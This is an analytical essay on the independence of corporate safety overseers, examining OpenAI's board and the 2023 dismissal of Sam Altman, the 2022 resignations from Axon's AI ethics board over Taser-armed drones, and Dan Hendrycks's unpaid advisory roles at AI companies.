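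The members also have divided loyalties. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board in September also sat on the company's board. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The nonprofit itself owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the nonprofit nearly $20 billion that it could have given away, even if no director owned shares.

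The assessors have technical staff who can examine the models, but they cannot stop a release. The committee can, but it appears to have no staff of its own. OpenAI could follow the internal audit model and let the committee choose the assessors, rule on their requests for access and decide whether to invite them back, while management still handled administrative tasks such as issuing laptops.

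## OpenAI's board: directors without equity who dismissed the chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a much stronger use of power than delaying a release, as the company's Safety and Security Committee has done. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him were unpaid outsiders with no shares in the company, and no shareholder could vote them out. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

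### A nonprofit board in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Four years later it created a company that could raise money from investors and give equity to its staff, while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the terms. The company capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

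Only a minority of the directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time. When the mission might conflict with the interests of investors and employees, only directors without stakes could vote. These rules were much stricter than those of the stock exchanges, which let independent directors own as many shares as they like.

The announcement gave one example of such a conflict, decisions about payouts to investors and employees, but did not specify who would decide whether other decisions counted. Replacing a chief executive can greatly affect the value of investors' stakes. However, the board apparently did not apply the rule when it dismissed Altman in 2023, since one of the directors who voted to dismiss him was an employee with a stake of his own.

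By then the board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal, it said that a majority of the board was independent and that "the independent directors do not hold equity in OpenAI". It mentioned no other test of independence. The majority claim was correct after Altman and Brockman left, when three of the four remaining directors were outsiders. Before that, the three outsiders made up half the board, so the claim would have been correct only if OpenAI also counted Altman, who said he had no equity, as independent.

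A test based on equity can also miss business ties. 9to5Mac (2024) quoted a statement that described Quora as "a large customer of OpenAI" and called it helpful to have a customer on the board. Quora also ran Poe, a chatbot app that competed with some of OpenAI's products. D'Angelo could therefore gain or lose from OpenAI's decisions without owning shares in it. He might have failed the New York Stock Exchange's independence test if Quora's payments to OpenAI were large enough.

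### Three hours a week without pay

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists what the nonprofit and its related companies paid each director. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo each worked an estimated three hours a week and were paid nothing.

| Director | Reported pay in 2023 | Part in the dismissal | On the board after Altman's return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | $64,957 | Dismissed | Not until March 2024 |
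| Greg Brockman | $65,000 | Lost his seat and resigned from the company | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | $300,000 | Voted for it, then regretted it | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | $0 | Voted for it | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | $0 | Voted for it | No |
| Helen Toner | $0 | Voted for it | No |

OpenAI had paid some outside directors before. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's tax filings, shows that Shivon Zilis received $200,000 in 2020, $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. Will Hurd, a former congressman, received $67,433 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. Both had left the board before the dismissal. The rules about stakes did not prevent directors from taking fees, but the three who voted against Altman received none.

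The directors' hours may have mattered more than their pay. Three hours a week is very little time to oversee a company of roughly 770 people. The nonprofit itself reported only two employees in 2023, so the directors had hardly any staff to check what management told them.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. Brockman, who chaired the board, was not at the meeting. The public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but included no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

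They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his job. He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people were leaving, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no vote. As Confino (2023) explained, the directors did not answer to shareholders. Investors and staff spent the weekend trying to change the directors' minds. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati herself championed the effort to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

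On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed three days after voting for the dismissal and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

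Many of the signatories also stood to make money from a planned share sale, which the dismissal put in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year.

Like Murati, Shear was an unreliable ally for the board. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. OpenAI's tax filing shows he earned $3,720 for his brief time in charge.

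Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. OpenAI also agreed to an outside review. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at that point. Fortune (2023) reported Altman's formal reinstatement on 29 November. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board.

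### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review, and in December OpenAI (2023) named the law firm they had chosen, WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the lawyers reached these conclusions:

- The board's statement of 17 November gave its real reasons. The dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman.
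- The directors were not acting on worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors were within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require them to.
- They acted in a hurry, did not warn key stakeholders, and neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman respond to their concerns.
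- They expected to reduce management problems and did not foresee that the company would be thrown into turmoil.

OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that the earlier board had "acted in good faith".

The review also had a problem with independence. Both members of the committee had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should have gone would have undermined the settlement that gave them their seats. They also chose the lawyers and published only their own summary of what the lawyers found. The most credible parts of that summary are the findings that Altman's opponents had been honest about their reasons and had acted within their powers, since a committee that only wanted to defend him would have been unlikely to volunteer them.

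### What the directors said later

Toner gave a fuller account on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors kept their plan to dismiss Altman secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them.

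Her account can be consistent with WilmerHale's finding about product safety. Directors who catch a chief executive misinforming them about safety procedures may dismiss him because they no longer trust him, without believing that any particular product is dangerous. They would also have good reason to worry about what else he had not told them.

But Toner had her own dispute with Altman. In October 2023 she co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the restraint of its competitor Anthropic. Altman complained, and by her account he tried to get her off the board. She may still have been right about his candour, but refusing equity does not prevent this kind of personal conflict.

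Sutskever testified about the crisis in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct at the request of the independent directors, relying heavily on screenshots from Murati. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

OpenAI's filing for 2023 lists three outside directors who left that year before the dismissal: Zilis, Hurd and the investor Reid Hoffman. Their departures left a board of six, on which Altman's four opponents had a majority, whereas they would have been one vote short on a board of nine. Whether the board could act against its chief executive therefore depended partly on which seats happened to be empty.

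### Whether the directors' independence worked

The dismissal was very bad for shareholders, at least in the short run. OpenAI was growing fast, and its staff were about to sell shares at a high price. A director with 0.01% of a company worth $86 billion would have had $8.6 million at risk. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had no such stake and no fees to lose, and refusing pay and equity ought to make dissent easiest in such a case.

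In their letter, OpenAI staff also accused the directors of telling the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the letter was accurate, at least some of the directors were prepared to put the nonprofit's purpose ahead of the entire value of the business, which few directors with their savings in the company would say.

Sutskever, the one director who changed sides, was also the one with a salary and a stake, which suggests that money influenced him. However, his financial interest had not stopped him from doing more than anyone to start the process. He also worked every day with the people who were threatening to leave and had spent eight years building the company. Either of these could explain his change of mind even if money played no part.

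WilmerHale's findings weaken the argument a little. If the directors did not expect to destabilize the company, they were not knowingly sacrificing billions of dollars on Friday. By Monday they could see the danger, and the three outsiders' refusal to back down for another day is better evidence of independence than the original vote.

The evidence suggests that directors with nothing to gain from the share price are more willing to confront a successful chief executive. This does not contradict Bhagat, Carey and Elson's finding about directors with larger shareholdings, which concerned the heads of badly performing companies, whereas OpenAI's shareholders mostly wanted Altman to stay.

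### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

The board never lost its legal power to dismiss Altman. It could have refused every demand and kept control of the company, but the company would have had hardly any employees left.

Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. An engineer earning $500,000 a year who resigned and needed six months to find a comparable job would ordinarily lose $250,000 in pay. With a job waiting at Microsoft, the same engineer would lose almost none. The offer reduced what OpenAI's staff stood to lose by dissenting, as a secure contract does for a safety adviser. Microsoft could also supply the computing power a new research group would need, which few other employers could.

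The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back quickly, because the sale of their shares might collapse without him. It went ahead early the next year, after he had returned. Employees had accepted in the 2019 agreements that they could lose their stakes for the sake of the mission, but they still threatened to resign when that looked possible.

Nobody knows how many would have signed without the sale. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them little reason to think he deserved to be dismissed. Some may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had, and they might have been noticed if they held out, though their own signatures made little difference to the outcome. Nobody has published a comparison between employees with large holdings and recent recruits with few vested shares, which would help to separate financial motives from loyalty.

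Others drew broader conclusions from the reversal. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to consider whether the for-profit company was now effectively controlling the nonprofit. The law professors Fan and Nguyen listed "a management coup" among the consequences of OpenAI's dual structure. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they no longer believed companies' self-governance could reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They had lost the fight and were not neutral about it, but they had also served on the board for years in the hope that self-governance could withstand that pressure.

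### A rushed decision and a vague explanation

The board might have done better even with the same members and powers. It dismissed a popular chief executive during a share sale without first securing the support of his replacement, Murati. She had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, yet within two days she was working to bring Altman back.

Shear's response is the strongest evidence that the board explained itself badly. The directors had chosen him, he came from outside the company, and he had no known stake in the share sale. If the staff had objected only for financial reasons, he should have found it easier to support the board, but he demanded evidence too. In his deposition, Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

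Toner feared that Altman would block the board if he got any warning. That explains why the board kept its plan secret beforehand, but not why it gave staff so little detail afterwards. With more preparation, the directors could have had a documented list of incidents ready to show employees and Microsoft on the first day.

The directors' lack of equity did not cause these mistakes and could not have prevented them. But serving unpaid may have contributed indirectly, because directors who work three hours a week with almost no staff are poorly placed to investigate a chief executive, hire advisers and plan a succession in secret. Paying them for more of their time, without giving them equity, might have helped.

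The mistakes and the financial pressure also made each other worse. A vague statement left employees angry and suspicious, and Microsoft's offer gave them a way to act on those feelings almost at once. A better explanation might have won over enough staff to save the decision, or it might still have failed because 700 people had shares to sell and jobs waiting for them. The directors' independence helped them make the decision, but they needed the staff's cooperation to carry it out.

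### The board since the restructuring

OpenAI began paying its outside directors after the crisis. ProPublica's figures for 2024 range from $53,494 for Zico Kolter, who joined during the year, to $143,702 for Summers. D'Angelo, who had previously been unpaid, received $140,000. The fees are modest for people at this level and are not evidence that anyone became more compliant.

Fidji Simo received $127,500 as an OpenAI director in 2024 and accepted a senior executive job at the company the following year. There is no evidence that the prospect of that job influenced her as a director, but neither a ban on equity nor a limit on fees would have covered it.

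The restructuring of October 2025 changed the definition of independence. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company, OpenAI Group. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a majority of the company's directors must be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or members of management, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides whether they meet that last condition.

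The new test is an improvement in one respect, because it covers customers, friendships and future jobs as well as shares. It also prevents a chief executive from counting as independent just because he has no equity. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* pointed out that Altman would fail the test because he is an employee.

But the agreement contains no explicit ban on equity. A director could own shares and still count as independent if the other directors decided the shares would not affect that director's judgement. The old rule was narrow, but it was easier to check than one that depends on directors judging their own colleagues. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard its board applies and to name the directors who meet it.

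OpenAI's *Our structure* lists ten independent directors of the Foundation in addition to Altman. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo kept his seat. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) call for two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano and Kolter fill those seats. The other nine directors, including Altman, still serve on both boards.

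The restructuring might not protect the board in a repeat of 2023. Directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions on safety and security, but that rule might not have applied to Altman's dismissal if WilmerHale was right that the issue was trust. When the restructuring closed, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and the Foundation held 26%, so a collapse in the company's value would now hurt the charity as well.

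OpenAI at least did not choose Christiano for reassuring views. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and neither his statement nor the Foundation's mentions whether he still has any equity from that time or what the Foundation pays him. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all evaluations of AI models and any matters involving OpenAI. He wrote that joining the Foundation was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

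## Axon's ethics board: resignation as leverage

An adviser who has no vote can still resign. A company can ignore a critical memo, but it may struggle to explain why the people it chose to keep it honest have resigned. An adviser who takes no salary loses less money by resigning, so token pay ought to make the threat more believable. In June 2022, most of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, resigned over a plan to put armed drones in schools. The four years since then are a fair test of what resigning can achieve.

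### When a threat to resign has force

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers can tell that something is wrong when people leave, but they learn what it is from complaints. Complaints carry more weight from people who could leave, but people who can leave very easily may not bother to complain first. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

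A threat to resign puts exit behind an adviser's voice. It works only if people outside the company will notice the departure and if losing the adviser will hurt the company, which it won't if managers would be glad to see the adviser go. A company that thinks only about its own interests will give way when:

**Chance that the adviser leaves if ignored × cost of the departure to the company > gain from ignoring the advice**

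Suppose an adviser's departure would cost a company $5 million in bad publicity and lost business. If the adviser depends on a $300,000 salary, the chance of them leaving when their advice is ignored might be 20%, so ignoring it has an expected cost of $1 million. If the adviser works for a dollar and the chance is 60%, the expected cost is $3 million. The company would then give way on a decision worth $2 million, but it would still go ahead with a release worth $100 million.

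Refusing pay therefore makes an adviser's threat to resign more credible, but it doesn't make the resignation more damaging to the company. The damage depends on the adviser's reputation, how many colleagues leave at the same time, and whether they are free to explain why.

An adviser can also resign only once. After that the company chooses the replacement, and the colleagues who stay may be easier for it to deal with. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives an organization of its most forceful critics.

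### The board's terms and early influence

Axon (2018) announced in April 2018 that the board would advise it on its AI products, especially their effect on communities. Its members were outsiders with backgrounds in AI, law, civil liberties and policing.

Some of Axon's strongest critics never joined the board. Most of the people Axon invited from civil liberties and racial justice groups declined, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. On the day the board first met, a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP published a letter urging it to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras.

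The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) sets out the terms on which members served. The fees came to about $15,000 a year. Some members declined the payments for meetings, and others gave them to charity. The board's account of its pay mentions no shares, though a member could have bought Axon stock privately. Axon also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that organized the board's work. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

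These sums were probably small to most members, who had careers elsewhere, so working for nothing would have made resigning only slightly cheaper.

Two other terms turned out to matter more. First, Axon promised to discuss any product that raised ethical concerns with the board before launching it. This was one of several written "operating principles", which members had designed as commitments from the company to them. Second, the confidentiality agreements let members talk about a technology once Axon had made it public, but not about products still in development or any that Axon abandoned.

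For several years the board influenced Axon without anyone resigning. In 2019 it advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras, because the technology made too many mistakes and was less accurate for women and people of color. Axon pledged to follow this advice, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. The company also adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, a product that read licence plates, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting social media data after the board objected.

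Axon may have had its own reasons for some of these decisions. For example, unreliable face recognition could have led to wrongful arrests and lawsuits, so a cautious company might have made the same decision without the board's advice.

### From a limited pilot to drones in schools

Axon first raised the idea of a Taser-equipped drone with the board more than a year before the resignations. Police would use it in situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead regardless, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need, and they were starting to write a public report.

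On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was starting to develop drones that could stop such attacks. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes a system in which schools would keep the drones in their ceilings and a trained pilot would operate one remotely after a teacher pressed a panic button.

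Unlike the product the board had considered, this one would put drones in schools permanently and rely on constant surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* quotes Friedman saying he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, which the operating principles required.

Smith said he wanted to start a public conversation. In *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Balsamo (2022) reports that Smith told the Associated Press he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police at Uvalde, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. The same operating principles promised the board a discussion while Axon was still considering a risky new technology, and the board had never discussed using drones against school shooters. Axon could also have argued that it was announcing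 the start of development, several steps before a launch, but the promised discussion was due before development began.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time they objected both to the plan and to Axon bypassing its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not, and the broken commitment may have united people who disagreed about the drone. Friedman was among the nine, although his centre had received money from Axon.

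### Whether the resignations stopped the project

News reports differ on the order of events. The Associated Press reported that Axon halted the project after the resignations, but Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), which carried an early Reuters story, dates the halt to Sunday 5 June, the day before the formal announcement of the resignations. By then one member had already told Reuters that the plan was causing a mass exodus. In his statement about the pause, Smith called it "unfortunate" that some members had chosen to withdraw, so Axon evidently knew they were leaving.

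Members were already leaving when Axon agreed to the pause, and the concession did not bring them back, so the pause was not simply the result of a successful threat to resign. The impending departures may well have influenced Smith, but others were also pressing him. The digital rights group EFF had urged the public to challenge him in an online question-and-answer session. Nobody outside Axon can tell how much the resignations added to this pressure.

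The resignations seem to have attracted attention that the vote alone had not. The vote against the pilot had been confidential, and the members' report was unfinished. When Smith announced the drone himself, he freed the members to explain their objections. If Axon had developed it quietly, their confidentiality agreements would have limited them to a much vaguer explanation, and their departure would probably have drawn less press coverage.

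There is little sign that investors punished Axon. Dastin and Dave of Reuters reported that its shares rose nearly 6% after the company announced the drone and fell 0.5% on the day of the resignations. A fall that small could easily have had another cause, and the pause and the resignations became public at almost the same time.

Axon's customers are mostly police forces, and about 17,000 of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States used its products. Friedman said the board had struggled from the start to persuade Axon that its customer was the community, not the police. The resignations probably most impressed people worried about surveillance, but few of them could stop buying from Axon. An adviser's resignation might hurt an AI company more if engineers refused to work there or business customers worried about reliability.

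### Axon's drones and its new council

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In April 2023, it said it saw opportunities to explore "less-lethal robotic payloads", though it described the work as an early concept. In January that year, the former board members had published recommendations for anyone developing armed drones, including safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a rule that a human must always decide whether to use force.

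In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles. Some of them could carry a device that distracted people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. Axon told The Markup that September that it was still researching a Taser drone but had none for sale. Its spokesperson said interest was greatest where the drone might save the lives of officers and the public. Axon had pledged never to build lethal drones.

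Axon defends armed drones by arguing that a Taser is better than a bullet. It estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed. Axon hopes to sell the drones, so its estimate needs outside checking, but it did not share the analysis with The Markup. If the figure were even roughly right, though, blocking the drones would mean losing a chance to prevent many deaths. The four board members who supported the pilot may have had this in mind.

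Axon has since greatly expanded its ordinary drone business. DroneXL (2024) reported a joint offering with the American drone maker Skydio that included drones for responding to emergency calls. Axon then began offering Sky-Hero's machines to police forces across the United States (McNabb, *Axon Brings Sky-Hero Tactical Robotics Suite to U.S. Public Safety Agencies*, 2025). In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in Skydio and become its exclusive distributor for public safety in the US and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). These deals show that the resignations didn't deter Axon from the drone business, though they don't prove that it will arm its drones.

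Axon replaced the ethics board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". As of 2023, an Axon executive vice president led the council. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's recommendations and reports had apparently been removed from the site too.

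Axon calls the new council independent. The company's latest annual report (Axon, 2026) lists the council as an advisory board that gives its directors insight into responsible technology and helps with training and product reviews. The council may do useful work in private, but outsiders can no longer check whether Axon follows the advice it gets, as they could when the old board published its advice on face recognition.

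After the resignations, Axon's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in 2022 to $2.8 billion in 2025. Losing nine respected advisers may have hurt the company in other ways, such as by making it harder to recruit their successors, but any such harm was small enough for the company to withstand.

### The return of face recognition

The board's best-known success, Axon's pledge not to add face recognition to its body cameras, lasted longer than the pause on drones. In December 2025, more than six years after the pledge, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reported that up to 50 officers would use them for the rest of the month. The police had flagged 6,341 people for the cameras to detect.

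According to EFF, after 2019 Axon continued to research face recognition and consider adding it to its products. In an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, Smith described the Edmonton trial as "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. Friedman told the AP he was worried that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and outside expertise.

In 2019 the board advised Axon not to use face recognition until it was much more accurate and worked equally well for different groups, and said its use might never be justified even then. The board did not call for a permanent ban, so a company could return to the idea in good faith if accuracy had improved enough. The old board's members would have been well placed to judge whether it had, but most of them had resigned.

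Axon (2026) announced its newest body camera in October, saying it had 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and could run AI features not yet developed. Axon did not mention face recognition in the announcement, and described the advisory council as a key part of how the company innovates responsibly.

By arguing from the inside, the board obtained a delay of more than six years on face recognition. Ten months after members resigned over drones, Axon was publicly discussing armed robots again. The comparison suggests that arguing from the inside worked better than resigning, although the two products also differed in ways unrelated to the board. Smith, Axon's founder, had promoted a Taser drone for years, including in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, whereas Axon could postpone face recognition without giving up something he had championed.

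### What outsiders can learn when a director leaves

A resignation can warn other people even if it doesn't change the company's plans. American listed companies have to tell investors when a director resigns over a disagreement that an executive knows about, and they must publish any letter the director sends them about it. No similar rule covers safety advisers, who can leave without anyone outside the company finding out.

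*Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) studied outside directors who publicly announced their resignations, and distinguished those who left quietly from those who criticized the company as they left. The critics tended to leave companies with poor results and weak boards, as one might expect if directors resign in protest mainly when they cannot change things by staying. This pattern cannot show whether the protest improved the company afterwards.

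Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) examined a wider range of departures in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, concentrating on surprise departures that ordinary retirement could not easily explain. After these departures, the companies' profits and share prices did worse. The companies were also more likely to suffer an extreme fall in the share price, to have to correct their published accounts, or to face a class action for securities fraud.

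One explanation is that the directors expected trouble and left to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. Another is that the company did worse because it had lost a director who monitored its managers well. Both may be true. If directors leave because they expect bad news, the company loses their oversight when it most needs it.

The same problem could arise with safety advisers. An adviser who notices that a company is becoming reckless has a selfish reason to leave before a disaster, and one who has refused pay and equity has neither to lose by leaving. An adviser who leaves quietly, citing other commitments, protects their reputation, but the public learns almost nothing.

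A hypothetical calculation shows how much outsiders might learn from an adviser's unexplained resignation. Suppose 10% of AI companies are hiding a serious safety problem, and that in a given year advisers resign from 30% of those companies and from 10% of the others. Among 1,000 companies, 30 with a hidden problem and 90 without one would then lose an adviser. An outsider who heard about a resignation should raise the estimated chance of a hidden problem from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to ask questions, although three out of four of these resignations would be from companies without a hidden problem.

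A resignation is worth much more with a specific public explanation. The nine members who left Axon's ethics board named the product, gave the result of the vote and identified the commitment they believed the company had broken. Readers could check much of this against Axon's announcement and its published principles.

### The argument for staying

Giles Herdale stayed on Axon's ethics board when other members resigned, and told Reuters that he could have more influence "if I am in the tent than outside it". The board's earlier record supports his view, since its members had changed several products by staying and arguing. Someone also has to be inside to learn what a company is planning. The members who resigned had valued their "unparalleled view" of products that police technology companies were only thinking about.

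But the resignations also took away much of the board's influence. Reuters counted 12 members before the nine resigned, so only three stayed. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives the total as 13. If all eight opponents of the pilot were among the nine who resigned, everyone who stayed had voted for it. Within four months Axon had announced its new council, and Schuett and colleagues describe the old board as "effectively discontinued" from June 2022. Herdale's choice to stay was reasonable, but the board hardly lasted long enough for him to be proved right.

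Hirschman recognized another reason to stay, which applies especially well to dangerous technology. A customer who switches car brands no longer suffers from the old brand's faults, but an adviser who leaves an AI company can still be harmed, like everyone else, if its model causes a catastrophe. The worse the company behaves, the more important it may seem to have a sensible person inside.

That reasoning can keep someone in place indefinitely. Hirschman had in mind the officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign in public protest. James Thomson, who had worked in the Johnson White House, wrote about an "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence over the next. Colleagues also came to expect the resident doubter's objections, so they could listen politely and carry on as before.

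Refusing pay does not protect an adviser from this trap. Members of Axon's ethics board probably found it easier to leave than many AI safety advisers would, because they could continue their work on policing and civil liberties without seeing Axon's unreleased products.

An adviser can make the trap easier to escape by writing down, when they join, what would justify leaving. Axon's operating principles did something like this for its ethics board by giving members a shared standard for judging the company's conduct. An adviser to an AI company could commit to resigning if the company released a model without completing the tests it had promised, and could negotiate in advance for the right to explain the decision in public.

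## Dan Hendrycks as adviser to xAI, Scale AI and Meta

Dan Hendrycks gave up his advisory roles at AI companies on 18 November 2026, after more than three years as xAI's safety adviser for $1 a year. He said the companies were too constrained to improve matters much. Hours later, he told a conference in New York that the biggest AI training runs should stop indefinitely. He had chosen his terms to avoid conflicts of interest, so his record is the most direct test available of what such terms achieve.

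### Three companies and about $27

In the spring of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, warned that a new AI company under Elon Musk would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. According to TIME, Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company would approach safety, which led to his recruitment. He met Musk only late in the interviews. xAI picked someone who had publicly worried about its creation, unlike the companies that put friendly stock analysts on their boards. After joining, Hendrycks told TIME that he stood by the warning.

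By November 2024 he was also advising Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quoted him on the new role: "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity."

Much less is public about his role at Meta. Its start date and pay do not appear to be on record, and his 2024 statement about equity may predate it. One plausible link is Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI when Hendrycks became its adviser. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang joined Meta as chief AI officer in June 2025. That spring, Hendrycks and Wang had written a paper on AI and national security with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. These connections don't establish how Hendrycks came to advise Meta.

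| Company | Role began | Pay | Equity | Who described the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | $1 a year | None | Hendrycks, to TIME |
| Scale AI | By November 2024 | $12 a year | None | Hendrycks, in a statement |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public | Nobody, as far as is known |

The Wikipedia article *Dan Hendrycks* gives his pay at Scale AI as $1. The $11 discrepancy hardly matters, but outsiders would need to see the contract to resolve it and to learn whether the company had promised him anything for later.

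By his own figures, Hendrycks earned about $27 in total from xAI and Scale AI. If xAI had given him 0.01% of the company in 2023 and later share sales had halved that fraction, his stake would have been worth $12.5 million when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion. It is not public whether xAI ever offered him shares. If it did, refusing them was a much bigger sacrifice than taking a token salary.

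### The Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan

Hendrycks's main job throughout was running the Center for AI Safety, so the Center's donors matter too. Early ones included the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation, which together gave it millions of dollars. Both had links to Anthropic. Before it collapsed, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned about 8% of Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor. If those holdings had shaped the Center's views, we would expect it to have gone easy on Anthropic, and it plainly has not. But the grants were several years old by then, and a list of current donors would be more useful.

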